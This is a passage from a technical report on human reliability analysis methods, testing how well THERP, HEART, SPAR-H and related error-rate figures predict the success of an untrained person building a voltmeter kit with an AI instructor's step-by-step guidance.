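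In the mixed group, someone who has completed 50 steps without an error has about a 75 percent chance of belonging to the careful half, and therefore the same chance of finishing the remaining 70 steps correctly. In the uniform group, a perfect start gives no information about the person, and the chance of finishing correctly from there is 43 percent.

The 23-fold difference between the two halves is invented, and a smaller spread has a smaller effect. If half the people had an HEP of 0.006 and half had 0.018, the success rate for 120 steps would be 30 percent. But any spread around the same average gives a higher success rate than a uniform group would have. The three methods give a single nominal HEP for each kind of follower, so an analyst who only compounds that HEP leaves out this variation.

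### The effect of THERP's uncertainty bounds

THERP's bounds for the calm novice's HEP of 0.003 are 0.001 and 0.009. Over 120 steps, these give success rates of 89 and 34 percent, compared with a central estimate of 70 percent. For the hurried novice, Bell and Swain's wider error factor of 5 puts the HEP between 0.0024 and 0.06, which gives a success rate between 75 percent and 0.06 percent (about one kit in 1,700).

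These ranges assume that the HEP is wrong in the same direction for every step. That is reasonable when an analyst uses the same table entry 120 times, because an entry that is three times too low for one labelled part is probably too low for the others. If the uncertainties in the 120 HEPs were instead independent, the overestimates and underestimates would largely cancel, and the calm novice's success rate would be within a few percentage points of 64 percent. It would be below 70 percent because THERP's HEPs are medians of skewed distributions, and the mean for this entry is higher, at about 0.00375.

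Recovery narrows the range as well as raising it. If somebody fixes nine errors in ten, the hurried novice's bounds become 49 and 97 percent. An analyst would learn more about the chance of completing the kit by establishing that recovery rate than by better estimating how often the follower picks up the wrong part.

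## How well the methods predict trained operators

If THERP's error probability of 0.003 is wrong for qualified operators, there is little reason to expect it to be right for an untrained person. Researchers have compared the methods' predictions with recorded error rates, the performance of crews in simulators and operators' examination results. The results of all these tests depend on the analyst as well as the method, because the analyst has to decide which table entry or task type fits the work.

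### Thirty tasks with known error rates

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 experienced analysts to estimate error rates for the same 30 tasks. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI (Justification of Human Error Data Information), a quick proprietary method from the British nuclear industry. The analysts had two days and did not know the true error rates, which came from CORE-DATA, the database that NARA's developers later used. One of the true rates came from expert judgement, and the rest came from plant operations or simulators.

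*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that, on average, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded error rates. For a true error probability of 0.003, any estimate from 0.0003 to 0.03 would be within this range. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a paper that applies HEART to medication errors, reports that individual analysts achieved this for 60 to 87 percent of tasks, or 18 to 26 out of 30. JHEDI's estimates leaned furthest towards predicting too many errors, followed by HEART's and then THERP's. Bell and Holroyd report that no method outperformed the others.

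A factor of ten is a lenient standard. Someone who knew nothing about the tasks and answered 0.03 every time would meet it for every task with a true HEP between 0.003 and 0.3. The correlations are better evidence, since a constant guess would not correlate with the recorded rates. The estimates of 23 of the 30 analysts correlated significantly with those rates, so most analysts could tell to some extent which tasks were more error-prone.

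For a long job, the share of estimates within a factor of three matters more than the share within a factor of ten. If the analysts' errors were lognormal and centred on the true values, 72 percent within a factor of ten would imply about 39 percent within a factor of three. Bounds that covered nine estimates in ten would have to extend by a factor of about 33 in each direction, whereas most of THERP's table entries have an error factor of 3. The comparison is not exact, because THERP's bounds describe the uncertainty about one well-defined error, and the test also includes mistakes in choosing and combining entries. But anyone who uses the method faces both.

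The analysts also judged their own accuracy poorly. The overlap between their actual and perceived accuracy was 23 percent, and they were overconfident about as often as they were underconfident. An analyst's confidence in an estimate is therefore a weak reason to trust it.

Kirwan's tasks mostly resembled maintenance work, and the test excluded actions that required operators to reason from their own knowledge of the plant. The test is therefore less informative about reactor emergencies but more informative about the voltmeter kit, where the follower mostly carries out instructions.

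Two smaller tests applied the methods outside the nuclear industry. Maguire used HEART to estimate error rates for aircrew tasks such as landing and hovering, and the estimates were within a factor of ten of rates from US Army safety records. However, Maguire had to adjust the recorded rates because crews seldom report errors that cause no incident. Maguire also estimated the number of opportunities for error from the number of flights per year.

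Zimolong compared predictions with the performance of 48 people running a simulated factory. They failed to stop a machine for maintenance in time with a probability of 0.029. THERP predicted 0.016 with a multiplier of 2 and 0.024 with a multiplier of 3, both within a factor of two of the observed value. But Zimolong varied the participants' pay, their workload and the amount of information they had to handle to create 12 versions of the task, and THERP could not provide a separate estimate for each. Some of the errors may also have been deliberate, since delaying the shutdown let participants finish more parts.

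### Predictions for crews in simulators

Forester, Dang and colleagues (2014), in *The International HRA Empirical Study*, compared predictions with the performance of licensed crews at a simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen European crews and 13 teams of analysts took part, as Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, recounts. The study defined nine human failure events in accidents that began with a ruptured steam generator tube, and four in accidents that began with a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, describe how two teams fared with ASEP, a simplified version of THERP. Their predictions for four of the events show how far the numbers could be from the results:

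| Accident and difficulty of the event | ASEP prediction | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tube rupture, very difficult | 0.025 | 7 of 7 |
| Tube rupture, somewhat difficult | 0.025 | 2 of 14 |
| Tube rupture, somewhat difficult | 0.004 | 1 of 14 |
| Loss of water supply, somewhat difficult to difficult | 0.312 | 0 of 7 |

If the first prediction were right and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven failing would be about six in a trillion. Liao and colleagues considered the last prediction, a failure probability of 0.312, too high. It could still be right, because seven crews would all succeed about 7 percent of the time at that probability.

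The three tube-rupture predictions came from one team, which had assumed that crews no longer needed to diagnose anything once they had started the written emergency procedure. But the crews had to keep working out what the plant was doing and sometimes make new plans. SPAR-H similarly leaves open whether somebody following an AI's instructions is diagnosing or only acting, and these results are a reason not to assume that they are only acting. Finding a labelled resistor requires much less interpretation than following an emergency procedure, but working out why a calibration reading won't settle might require a lot.

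In the US HRA Empirical Study, four crews of five licensed operators responded to simulated events on their own plant's training simulator. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports results for four events. All four crews failed the hardest event, which followed a loss of cooling water and of the water that protects the reactor pumps' seals. Three of the four failed the next hardest. No crew failed the other two, although only three crews completed the easiest one.

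Nine teams of analysts had made predictions. Eight of them used four methods, with two teams per method: SPAR-H, ASEP, ATHEANA (a more narrative method from the US regulator) and a combined method from the electricity industry's research institute that used THERP for task execution. The ninth team used a hybrid of similar methods. Most methods ranked the events correctly, and the few errors were in the order of the two hardest.

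This is encouraging, but ranking the events was not a very demanding test, since almost every crew failed two of them and none failed the others. Many teams of analysts also underestimated the probability of failure for the hardest event. The analysts had visited the plant, watched a crew in training and interviewed the training staff, and some had learned from the International Study. Someone estimating error rates for the kit from a written description would have much less information.

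### How much analysts disagree

For most events in the US study, estimates from teams using the same method differed by a factor of ten or less. ASEP, ATHEANA and the combined industry method gave relatively consistent results, while SPAR-H was less consistent. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the calculated and measured results in the International Study together spanned nearly three orders of magnitude.

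Every team recognised which US event was the easiest, but their HEPs for it varied considerably, and a couple were much lower than the rest. Liao and colleagues concluded that analysts seem to lack a consensus on the baseline HEP when conditions are generally good. This is especially relevant to the kit because a follower with clear instructions, no deadline and nothing to fear is working in good conditions, so the estimate for the whole kit depends heavily on that baseline. Knowing which steps are easiest doesn't help much with that estimate if analysts can't agree on how often people get them wrong.

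An earlier exercise by the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, shows that the disagreement can persist even when everyone analyses the same error. Fifteen teams took part in various phases, using documents and video from a German reactor. In the final round of one task, the organisers specified everything except the probability that a worker would fail to notice that a valve port had not closed. The estimates still differed considerably. Some teams used different THERP tables, and teams using the same table often chose different rows.

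THERP nevertheless had the best agreement between analysts of any method in the exercise. Its results also agreed well with those of SLIM (the Success Likelihood Index Methodology), in which experts rate the conditions that influence success. But some teams had used THERP values to calibrate SLIM, so some of that agreement was to be expected, as it was between THERP and SPAR-H. The exercise had no measured error rates, so it could not show which teams were right.

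In Kirwan's test, HEART analysts differed in which task type they chose, and THERP analysts differed in how they divided the task into parts. The estimates for the kit had both problems.

Liao and colleagues found that detailed qualitative analysis usually helped teams understand how an accident would unfold, but did not always improve their estimates of error probability. The methods often gave little guidance on converting this understanding into a probability. Analysts also had to decide for themselves whether to allow for recovery from errors, and some left it out to keep their estimates cautious.

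### Whether the estimates err on the safe side

An estimated error probability that is reliably too high can still be useful, because people should then succeed at least as often as predicted. Alan Swain designed ASEP, published in 1987, to be somewhat conservative in this way. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (1995), by Gore, Dukelow and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, tested whether it was, using records of the simulator examinations that licensed operators take to renew their qualifications.

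The records contained 4,071 critical tasks, of which individual operators had failed 45 (1.1 percent). ASEP analyses take time, so the laboratory's examiners and an HRA analyst estimated HEPs for only a random sample of 162 tasks and all 45 failures. On average, ASEP's estimates were about twice the observed failure rate. Gore and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that the estimates were unrelated to the true failure probabilities.

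Most of ASEP's conservatism was in its larger HEPs, and its small HEPs showed little or no bias. The kit's HEPs for a calm follower are mostly small, so this test gives no reason to assume that they include a safety margin.

Some of this pattern would appear even if ASEP had no bias. Tasks end up in the group with the highest estimates partly because the analysts overestimated them, so that group's real failure rate will tend to be lower than estimated. In the group with the lowest estimates, the real rate will tend to be higher than estimated, which could hide some conservatism there.

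Another possible cause is multiplying for conditions that overlap. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, used a correlation of 0.588 between stress and complexity in reports from Korean nuclear plants. To allow for this correlation, they reduced SPAR-H's highest multiplier for each condition from 5 to 2.59. A task with the worst rating for both would then have a combined multiplier of about 6.7 instead of 25. But their calculation assumes that the original multipliers came from data in which the two conditions were correlated, and Boring and Blackman traced those multipliers to separate THERP entries.

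The examination test has other limits. Gore and colleagues had little information about each plant's equipment and procedures. They relied on examiners, whose years of watching operators take such tests may have made the estimates better than an ordinary analyst's. The data describe individuals in examinations, and Gore and colleagues did not study whether operators would perform equally well in a real accident.

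### How many observations a rare error needs

Simulator studies can show that an HEP of 0.025 is far too low for an event that every crew fails. They are much less useful for checking the small HEPs that make up most of the values in these methods, because they include too few attempts.

Suppose people attempt a step n times without an error. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper 95 percent bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. For large n, the bound is approximately

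p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. It would therefore take about 1,000 attempts without an error to show that an HEP is below 0.003, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.001.

The shortcut is too rough when there are very few attempts, so the exact bound is better. If none of 14 crews fails an event, its failure probability could still be as high as 0.19, or 0.53 if none of four crews fails. The US study's events with no failures are compatible with both THERP's 0.003 and an HEP more than a hundred times higher.

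Measuring a rate takes more data than showing that it is low. With 45 failures in 4,071 tasks, the 95 percent interval for the examination failure rate runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 percent, within roughly a third of the central figure. The same relative precision would take about 15,000 attempts for an HEP of 0.003 and about 45,000 for an HEP of 0.001.

Boring and colleagues note in their 2008 review that it is impractical to run reactor crews through the same simulated accident a thousand times. Researchers can create conditions that make errors more likely, but then it is uncertain whether those errors would matter in a real plant. They can also count errors on small tasks, such as reading a display or operating a switch, across many simulator sessions. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX programme and the US regulator's SACADA database both collect simulator data from trained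 operators, and can accumulate many more opportunities for error than a study of a few whole accidents.

Counting smaller pieces of work does not always add information about the whole job, though. If nine people build the kit without a single error, they complete 1,080 correct steps, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0028 on the HEP. Over 120 steps, this implies a success rate of at least 72 percent. Counting nine successes in nine kits gives the same lower bound. The step count would help predict a job of a different length only if its steps were similar. It would still cover only nine people, who might all happen to be unusually careful.

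### What this accuracy means for 120 steps

Under good conditions, with an experienced analyst, a well-described task and trained people doing it, a user can expect an estimate to be within a factor of ten of the true HEP about seven times in ten. From the lognormal calculation, it would be within a factor of three perhaps four times in ten. The effect on the predicted chance of completing 120 steps without an error, with no recovery, is as follows:

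| Estimated HEP | True HEP ten times lower | Three times lower | Estimate correct | Three times higher | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 96% | 89% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.003 | 96% | 89% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 89% | 67% | 30% | 3% | 0.0003% |

If the calm novice's error probability of 0.003 is off by a factor of three, the true value could be as low as 0.001, at which the job usually succeeds, or as high as 0.009, at which it usually fails. With a possible error of a factor of ten, the job's chance of success could be almost anything.

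The same uncertainty affects the predicted success rate much less in a short task. With an estimated HEP of 0.003, a ten-step task should succeed 97 percent of the time, and if the true HEP is three times higher, the success rate is still 91 percent. The methods' rankings of error probabilities are also better supported than their absolute values, so an analyst could more safely use the methods to decide which of the kit's steps to make easier than to predict how many kits will work.

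## Whether the figures apply to people without training

Even for trained staff, the methods' estimates are often wrong by a factor of three and sometimes by a factor of ten. They are even less certain for the person building the voltmeter kit, because that person is untrained and some of the kit's steps differ from the work of the staff whose errors the figures describe.

### The people behind the figures

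| | Staff behind the figures | Untrained follower | Likely effect on the follower's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | An employer chose them, and many hold licences | Anyone who decides to try | Higher and more variable |
| Knowledge | They know what each control does and what a normal reading looks like | Only what the AI instructor explains | Higher |
| Practice | They have done the task, or one like it, many times | This is the first attempt | Higher |
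| Other people | Supervisors and colleagues catch some errors | Nobody except the AI instructor | Depends on the AI |
| Workload | Several demands at once, and sometimes an emergency | One instruction at a time and no deadline | Lower |
| Habits | Long practice tempts them to work from memory | No habits to fall back on | Lower for skipped steps |

The follower has the advantage in the last two rows. Bell and Swain's operators didn't use the document because they knew their cooldown procedure so well, and a beginner is unlikely to make that mistake.

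Staff knowledge can also hide faults in the instructions. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's draft collection of error data for the NRC, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, describes a written procedure for testing a plant's emergency feedwater system. The procedure listed the control actions in the wrong order, but the staff worked out the right order and made only one error in 1,200 tests. A beginner would probably have followed the procedure as written. The low error rate therefore reflects the staff's knowledge at least as much as the quality of the document.

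Error rates also depend on colleagues. In another study in the collection, operators looking for information on a large display made errors 15 percent of the time when working alone and 6 percent of the time in teams with independent checking.

None of the methods has an experience level for people outside the workforce. Even THERP's novices are qualified staff, and SPAR-H's low experience level is meant for plant employees. HEART's condition for inexperience refers to an "operator". The baseline in IDHEAS-DATA is professional staff with adequate training. The conditions that raise their error rates include infrequent refresher courses, too little hands-on practice, and being fully trained but inexperienced, but there is no entry for having no training.

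An analyst can still choose the lowest level for the follower and calculate an answer, but this means extrapolating beyond the people the figures cover.

### Slips and inabilities

A slip is an occasional error in something the person can do. For example, a follower who can read labels picks up the wrong resistor three times in 1,000. An HEP describes this kind of error well, and a second attempt will nearly always succeed.

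An inability is something the person cannot yet do, such as make a sound solder joint. They will fail nearly every time until they learn how, and much less often afterwards. Until they learn, a second attempt will probably fail too, and they may not recognise the failure.

Suppose ten of the kit's 20 manual steps turn out to be hard for the follower, with a failure probability of 0.2 each. The other 110 steps are easy and have THERP's HEP of 0.003. The chance of completing the kit without an error is

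0.997¹¹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.72 × 0.11 = 0.077

or about one kit in 13. The ten hard steps contribute 2 expected errors, and the 110 easy ones contribute 0.33.

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Halve the error rate on the easy steps | 9% |
| Eliminate all errors on the easy steps | 11% |
| Halve the failure rate on the hard steps | 25% |
| Eliminate all failures on the hard steps | 72% |

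The hard steps also account for most of the uncertainty in the chance of success. If THERP's 0.003 is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the chance is between 4 and 10 percent. If the 0.2 is wrong by the same factor, the chance ranges from less than 0.01 percent to 36 percent. The methods help most with estimating the 0.003, which has the smaller effect on the result.

The 0.2 is hypothetical, and for inabilities even an accurate average can mislead. Here are three ways in which followers could fail a fifth of the hard steps:

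| Pattern of failures | Chance of completing the kit |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a 0.2 chance of failing each hard step | 8% |
| One person in five fails every hard step, and the others never fail one | 57% |
| Everyone fails the first two hard steps and succeeds at the other eight | 0% |

In the last case, a follower who first practised twice on scrap material would have a 72 percent chance of success. These cases call for different remedies, but a table that records only the average of 0.2 does not show which case applies.

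### Manual work

Most of the figures concern reading information and operating controls. The Korean HuREX programme, for example, sorts operators' work into 22 types of task, listed in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024). Eight involve gathering information, such as reading a value or checking an alarm. Only three cover operating equipment as instructed: setting a control to one of its positions, adjusting it to a given value, and working it continuously to guide a process. None of the 22 covers cutting, joining or aligning parts.

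In *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data for Estimation*, a paper on the NRC's newer approach, Xing and Chang (2018) list failures of craft skill and of fine finger movements among the ways an action can go wrong. They also say there are not enough data to calculate probabilities for every kind of failure on the list.

Maintenance staff at German nuclear plants who reassembled components without a written procedure put a part in the wrong position once in 36 attempts, compared with once in 888 with a procedure. This is only weak support for good instructions, because each rate rests on a single error, and one error in 36 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.15. The staff also rarely did the job without a procedure, so lack of practice may explain part of the difference. The error was misremembering where a part went, which instructions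 can prevent much more easily than they can make up for a lack of manual skill.

In IDHEAS-DATA, Xing and colleagues include a table of the lowest error rates that people achieve, which lists 0.0009 for soldering during maintenance at a processing plant and 0.0048 for selecting a component. Selecting a component was thus about five times as error-prone as soldering. Somebody who has never held a soldering iron would almost certainly make more errors soldering than selecting the component. This is a serious problem because the methods are best at ranking tasks, and here even the ranking would probably be wrong.

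Judgment by eye, ear or touch is also hard to replace with an explanation. One study in the collection followed nurses during two days of intensive training in telling alarm sounds apart:

| Time | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Start of day 1 | 0.58 |
| End of day 1 | 0.41 |
| Start of day 2 | 0.48 |
| End of day 2 | 0.32 |

The nurses improved each day and lost some of the improvement overnight. Learning to see whether solder has bonded properly may be easier, but the problem is similar. THERP's rate of 0.001 for misreading a digital display, by contrast, depends on a skill that almost every adult already has.

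### How much training changes error rates

IDHEAS-DATA also has a table on training and experience. These entries allow a direct comparison:

| Error | More training | Less training | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to use a portable emergency generator correctly | 0.036 | 0.36 | Expert judgment |
| Carrying out a complex response incorrectly | 0.0038 | 0.051 | Expert judgment |
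| Misinterpreting a procedure | 0.0032 | 0.073 | Expert judgment |
| Failing to detect signs of a ruptured steam generator tube | 0.14 | 0.45 | Experiment with students |
| Missing rare targets, with or without feedback on results | 0.1 | 0.2 | Experiment with students |

Xing and colleagues report that experts estimated poor training raises error rates in carrying out actions by a factor of about 10, but operating records and experiments show a factor of only 2 to 5. The experts may have overestimated the effect. The measurements may also exclude the worst-prepared people, since plants don't let them operate the controls.

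The "less training" column doesn't describe untrained people either. The 15 graduate students in the steam generator experiment had studied nuclear engineering for about five years before the researchers trained them on the tasks. Six months later, before any refresher training, their error rate had doubled from 0.14 to 0.28.

Other entries are weaker evidence. One gives HEPs that researchers calculated with SPAR-H for the Fukushima accident, so it cannot be used to check SPAR-H. Another comes from a study of four crews, in which operators who were new to a type of reactor made fewer errors per trial (0.002) than those who knew it (0.008). Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their sources on training are limited.

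### Students and licensed operators

Some of the best direct comparisons come from Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator that runs on a laptop. Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Idaho developed it, partly to let researchers collect error data without licensed operators. In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) compared 20 students with 20 professional operators from Korean plants. Each person worked alone through six scenarios, following paper procedures and using the controls mostly by mouse click.

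The students made 0.009 errors per task and the operators made 0.006, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). At those rates, the students would complete 120 steps without an error 34 percent of the time, and the operators 49 percent.

In THERP, inexperience does not change the HEP for calm step-by-step work but doubles the HEP under stress. In the experiment, however, the gap between students and operators was not significantly larger in simulated emergencies than in normal operation. But the emergencies hardly raised anyone's error rate, so they may not have been stressful enough to test the rule.

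The 2024 report covers 36 students and 36 operators and adds a more complicated simulator, the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS). The report's Rancor totals match the error rates from 2022, so the Rancor part is probably the same experiment rather than a replication.

| Simulator and task | Students' errors | Operators' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rancor, all tasks | 78 of 8,307 (0.009) | 54 of 8,368 (0.006) |
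| Rancor, comparing values | 0 of 1,056 | 0 of 1,082 |
| Rancor, setting a simple control | 2 of 1,342 (0.0015) | 2 of 1,323 (0.0015) |
| Rancor, adjusting a control to a given value | 23 of 556 (0.04) | 17 of 565 (0.03) |
| Rancor, guiding a process continuously | 22 of 44 (0.50) | 15 of 43 (0.35) |
| CNS, all tasks | 86 of 9,048 (0.010) | 28 of 9,360 (0.003) |
| CNS, identifying the plant's overall condition | 9 of 30 (0.30) | 0 of 30 |

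The students were as reliable as the professionals at comparing values and setting simple controls. Adjusting controls and guiding processes made up 7 percent of their opportunities for error in Rancor but 58 percent of their errors. The hard steps similarly account for most of the error probability in the kit calculation.

Students made errors at about 1.5 times the operators' rate in Rancor and 3.2 times in CNS, the more complex simulator. Across both simulators, students made 14 errors by doing things that were not in any procedure, while operators made three. This difference supports the suspicion that such extra acts matter more for beginners.

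The equipment and the situation can matter more than the person. In HuREX, licensed operators in a full-scale digital control room made 37 errors in 2,762 attempts to set a simple control. Their error rate of 0.013 was about nine times the rate for either students or professionals in Rancor. The HuREX crews were also handling simulated accidents and equipment failures in a much more complicated control room, so the difference can't be attributed to the full-scale control room alone. But applying a rate from either setting to a task at home could introduce a larger error than ignoring the difference between students and professionals.

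These students were final-year undergraduates or graduate students in nuclear engineering who had taken courses in reactor control and simulator operation, so they were not untrained followers. In the 2022 experiment, they also had about three hours of training on Rancor. The simulator required no manual skill beyond using a mouse.

### The first few attempts

*An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects When Using a Simplified Nuclear Simulator* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly such students improve. Sixteen of them used Rancor in four sessions about two weeks apart, with four scenarios in each session. The last column of the table below applies each error rate to a 120-step job.

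| Session | Errors per task | Chance of 120 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0236 | 6% |
| Second | 0.0125 | 22% |
| Third | 0.0075 | 41% |
| Fourth | 0.0067 | 45% |
| Professional operators, from the earlier experiment | 0.0059 | 49% |

In the first session, the students made four times as many errors per task as the operators. From the second session on, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though an experiment with 16 students could easily have missed a moderate difference.

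Nearly all of this improvement took place within two months. THERP and SPAR-H put everyone with less than six months' experience in their lowest category, which therefore includes the steepest part of the learning curve. A person building one kit stays on that part of the curve. They may improve between the first solder joint and the fourteenth, but they will never reach the equivalent of the students' fourth session.

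### Patients and other lay users

Patients and relatives often use medical equipment at home that was first designed for professionals, so home medical devices are an obvious place to look for lay people's error rates. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the American regulator FDA, told manufacturers that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and advised them to give more weight to how much harm an error could do. FDA issued a new edition in August 2026.

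Parts of HRA are still useful for these devices. University of Maryland CERSI (2013), a centre for regulatory science, held a workshop that covered analysing tasks, classifying errors and finding their causes. None of this depends on error rates from another group of people. An analyst can list the ways a patient might misuse a pump without knowing how often each will happen. A list of likely errors with the kit would also be useful, even if every HEP beside it were wrong.

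There seems to be no equivalent of THERP's tables for lay users. The regulator's approach may also explain why making one hasn't been a priority. A manufacturer can redesign a confusing device and watch people use it, which is more useful than estimating how often the old design would have confused them.

### The case for using the figures anyway

HEART's supporters reasonably argue that it can be used more widely. Bell and Williams stress that it is not specific to the nuclear industry and that its multipliers draw on a vast range of studies. They say analysts can apply it confidently to situations that are "not task, context or person specific".

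This is fairly convincing for conditions such as distraction and time pressure, which probably affect amateurs and technicians in much the same way. HEART's multiplier of 3 for inexperience also fits the simulator results, in which students made between 1.5 and 4 times as many errors as operators. Those results provide no similar support for the multiplier of 17 for unfamiliarity. But Bell and Williams accepted only studies whose participants represented the working population, and a multiplier still has to be applied to a suitable nominal HEP. Multiplying a professional's rate for soldering by 3 would give 0.0027, which is too low to be a believable failure rate for someone's first joint.

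Xing and colleagues argue that the IDHEAS methods extend to new situations because the methods are based on how people think and act rather than on particular equipment. They name portable emergency equipment and digital controls as new applications. Both would be new technology for existing staff, so success there would be little evidence that the methods work for untrained people.

Xing and Chang add that error rates from laboratory experiments are broadly consistent with those from complex simulations, and could serve as a baseline for real work. If so, experiments with ordinary volunteers might supply the missing rates for lay users. But Altman's group had to reduce its laboratory rates more than a hundredfold to match field experience. The ratio between inexperienced and experienced people's error rates may transfer better than the rates themselves. In a driving experiment that Xing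 and Chang cite, the error rate on simple tasks was 12 percent for experienced drivers and 21 percent for inexperienced ones. Both rates are far higher than those in Rancor, but their ratio of 1.75 is close to the ratio of 1.5 between students and operators in Rancor.

The strongest argument for applying the figures to untrained people is that some steps need no training. Any literate adult can find a labelled part or flip a marked switch, and the students matched the operators on Rancor's simplest tasks. Two errors in 1,342 attempts are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.005, so THERP's 0.003 is plausible for these steps.

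A complete beginner is less certain to do as well on the first attempt. If the kit's 110 easy steps had the students' error rate of 0.0015 for simple controls, the follower would complete all of them without error 85 percent of the time. If the rate were instead THERP's 0.003, multiplied by four to match the students' first session, the figure would be 27 percent. Yang and colleagues did not report which tasks caused the early errors, so the rate for simple steps may have risen much less. But their participants already knew how a reactor works, while the follower has never seen the inside of a voltmeter.

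## How an AI instructor changes the calculation

An AI instructor can help the person building the voltmeter kit in several ways, each of which changes a different quantity in the error calculation.

| What the instructor does | What it changes | Existing figures |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one step at a time | Probability of an omission | THERP: 0.01 with a long unticked list, 0.001 with one spoken instruction |
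| Answers questions | Probability of a wrong diagnosis | SPAR-H: 0.01 before corrections |
| Fits the detail to the person | Multiplier for procedures | SPAR-H: 5 if poor, 1 if nominal |
| Sets the pace and reassures | Multiplier for stress | THERP, novice doing step-by-step work: 4 if moderately high, 1 if optimum |
| Watches and checks | Share of errors that somebody corrects | THERP: between 50 and 99 percent |

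All of these figures describe documents or human colleagues. The instructor also adds a new source of failure, because its instructions can be wrong.

### Instructions, questions and pace

By THERP's figures, someone who works through 120 printed steps without ticking them off has a 30 percent chance of not skipping any. If they hear one spoken instruction at a time, the chance is 89 percent. Part of the benefit is that they cannot lose their place. Swain and Guttmann describe operators who look up from a procedure to read a gauge, return to the wrong line and miss an instruction. They also estimate that people with a checklist misuse it half the time, for example by doing several steps before ticking them all off. An instructor that waits for each step to be finished makes both mistakes harder to make.

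The follower could still say "done" out of habit. Swain and Guttmann treat forgotten items as negligible if a supervisor asks about each one by name, but they also mention operators who wrongly tell a supervisor they have reopened a valve. Asking which way the stripe on the diode points is probably safer than asking whether the step is finished.

Even if the AI does most of the reasoning, the follower has to observe and report what is happening, which Whaley and colleagues count as part of diagnosis. If the follower misreads the display, the AI may reason correctly from a wrong number. An analyst would also need an error probability for the AI's share of the diagnosis, which SPAR-H does not supply.

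Being able to ask questions is most useful when something unexpected happens. A checklist for judging procedures in Swain and Guttmann's draft warns that many procedures assume every test will give an acceptable result. A printed manual for the kit might make the same assumption, but an AI can suggest what to try when the display stays blank.

According to the same checklist, a procedure should suit the least qualified person allowed to use it, and its steps should average no more than 1.5 actions each. Whoever writes a printed manual has to guess who that person is, while an AI can add detail when the particular person following its instructions hesitates.

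Swain and Guttmann estimate that correcting the serious faults in typical plant procedures would reduce the related HEPs by a factor of 3 to 10. Those faults included names that didn't match the control panel and instructions that omitted how the equipment should respond. The estimate therefore supports replacing a bad manual, but is weak evidence of how much an AI would improve on a good one. More detail can also hinder people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with no laboratory experience found ChatGPT o1's answers too long, and that reading them slowed the work.

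Pace and reassurance could matter more. If an instructor could make a hurried novice as calm as an unhurried one, THERP's HEP would fall from 0.012 to 0.003 and the kit's success rate would rise from 23 to 70 percent. Catching three errors in four would have the same effect. An instructor cannot remove a deadline, but it might reduce stress by warning the follower that solder smokes. Whaley and colleagues associate high stress with unanticipated events, and they rate stress in an expected situation as nominal even if it causes some anxiety. The job could also be too relaxing, since THERP doubles HEPs when stress is very low, and obeying 120 simple commands could become dull.

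### What a checker catches

THERP's closest human equivalent to an AI instructor is a two-person team in which one person reads the instructions aloud and checks the work while the other carries it out. Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between the two people and a 0.5 chance that the reader misses an error, because the reader's part in the work is passive. Their other values for checkers are lower. The last column applies each one to a hurried novice with an HEP of 0.012 per step, assuming that the follower fixes every error the checker finds:

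| Type of checking | Chance of missing an error | Chance of completing the kit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 23% |
| The person reading out the instructions also checks | 0.5 | 49% |
| Routine checking without written material | 0.20 | 75% |
| Routine checking with a checklist or procedure | 0.10 | 87% |
| A special, one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 | 93% |
| Hands-on checking that includes a measurement | 0.01 | 99% |

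An AI instructor reads out the instructions, follows a written procedure and watches a novice, so an analyst could argue for 0.5, 0.10 or 0.05. Depending on the choice, the success rate ranges from 49 to 93 percent. THERP's uncertainty bounds for routine checking with a checklist are also 0.05 to 0.5.

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found 30 to 90 percent of defects. In one experiment, experienced electronics inspectors found 45 percent of the defects on the first inspection and about 15 percent more on each of the next two. They found essentially nothing more after the sixth.

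Human checkers miss errors partly because they don't expect any. Swain and Guttmann say that a checker who trusts the operator will often look at an obvious error and not see it. Inspectors also do worse when defects are rare, when they are looking for several kinds of defect at once, and when they only watch. Later checkers may regard checking as make-work.

An AI has no obvious reason to check less carefully at step 90 than at step 1, and it can compare every step with the instruction in the same way. It also doesn't have to assume that the follower is right. These are good reasons to hope for better than 0.5. But training can also bias a model toward finding no errors. If nearly all the actions in its training examples are correct, it can achieve high accuracy by labeling almost every action correct.

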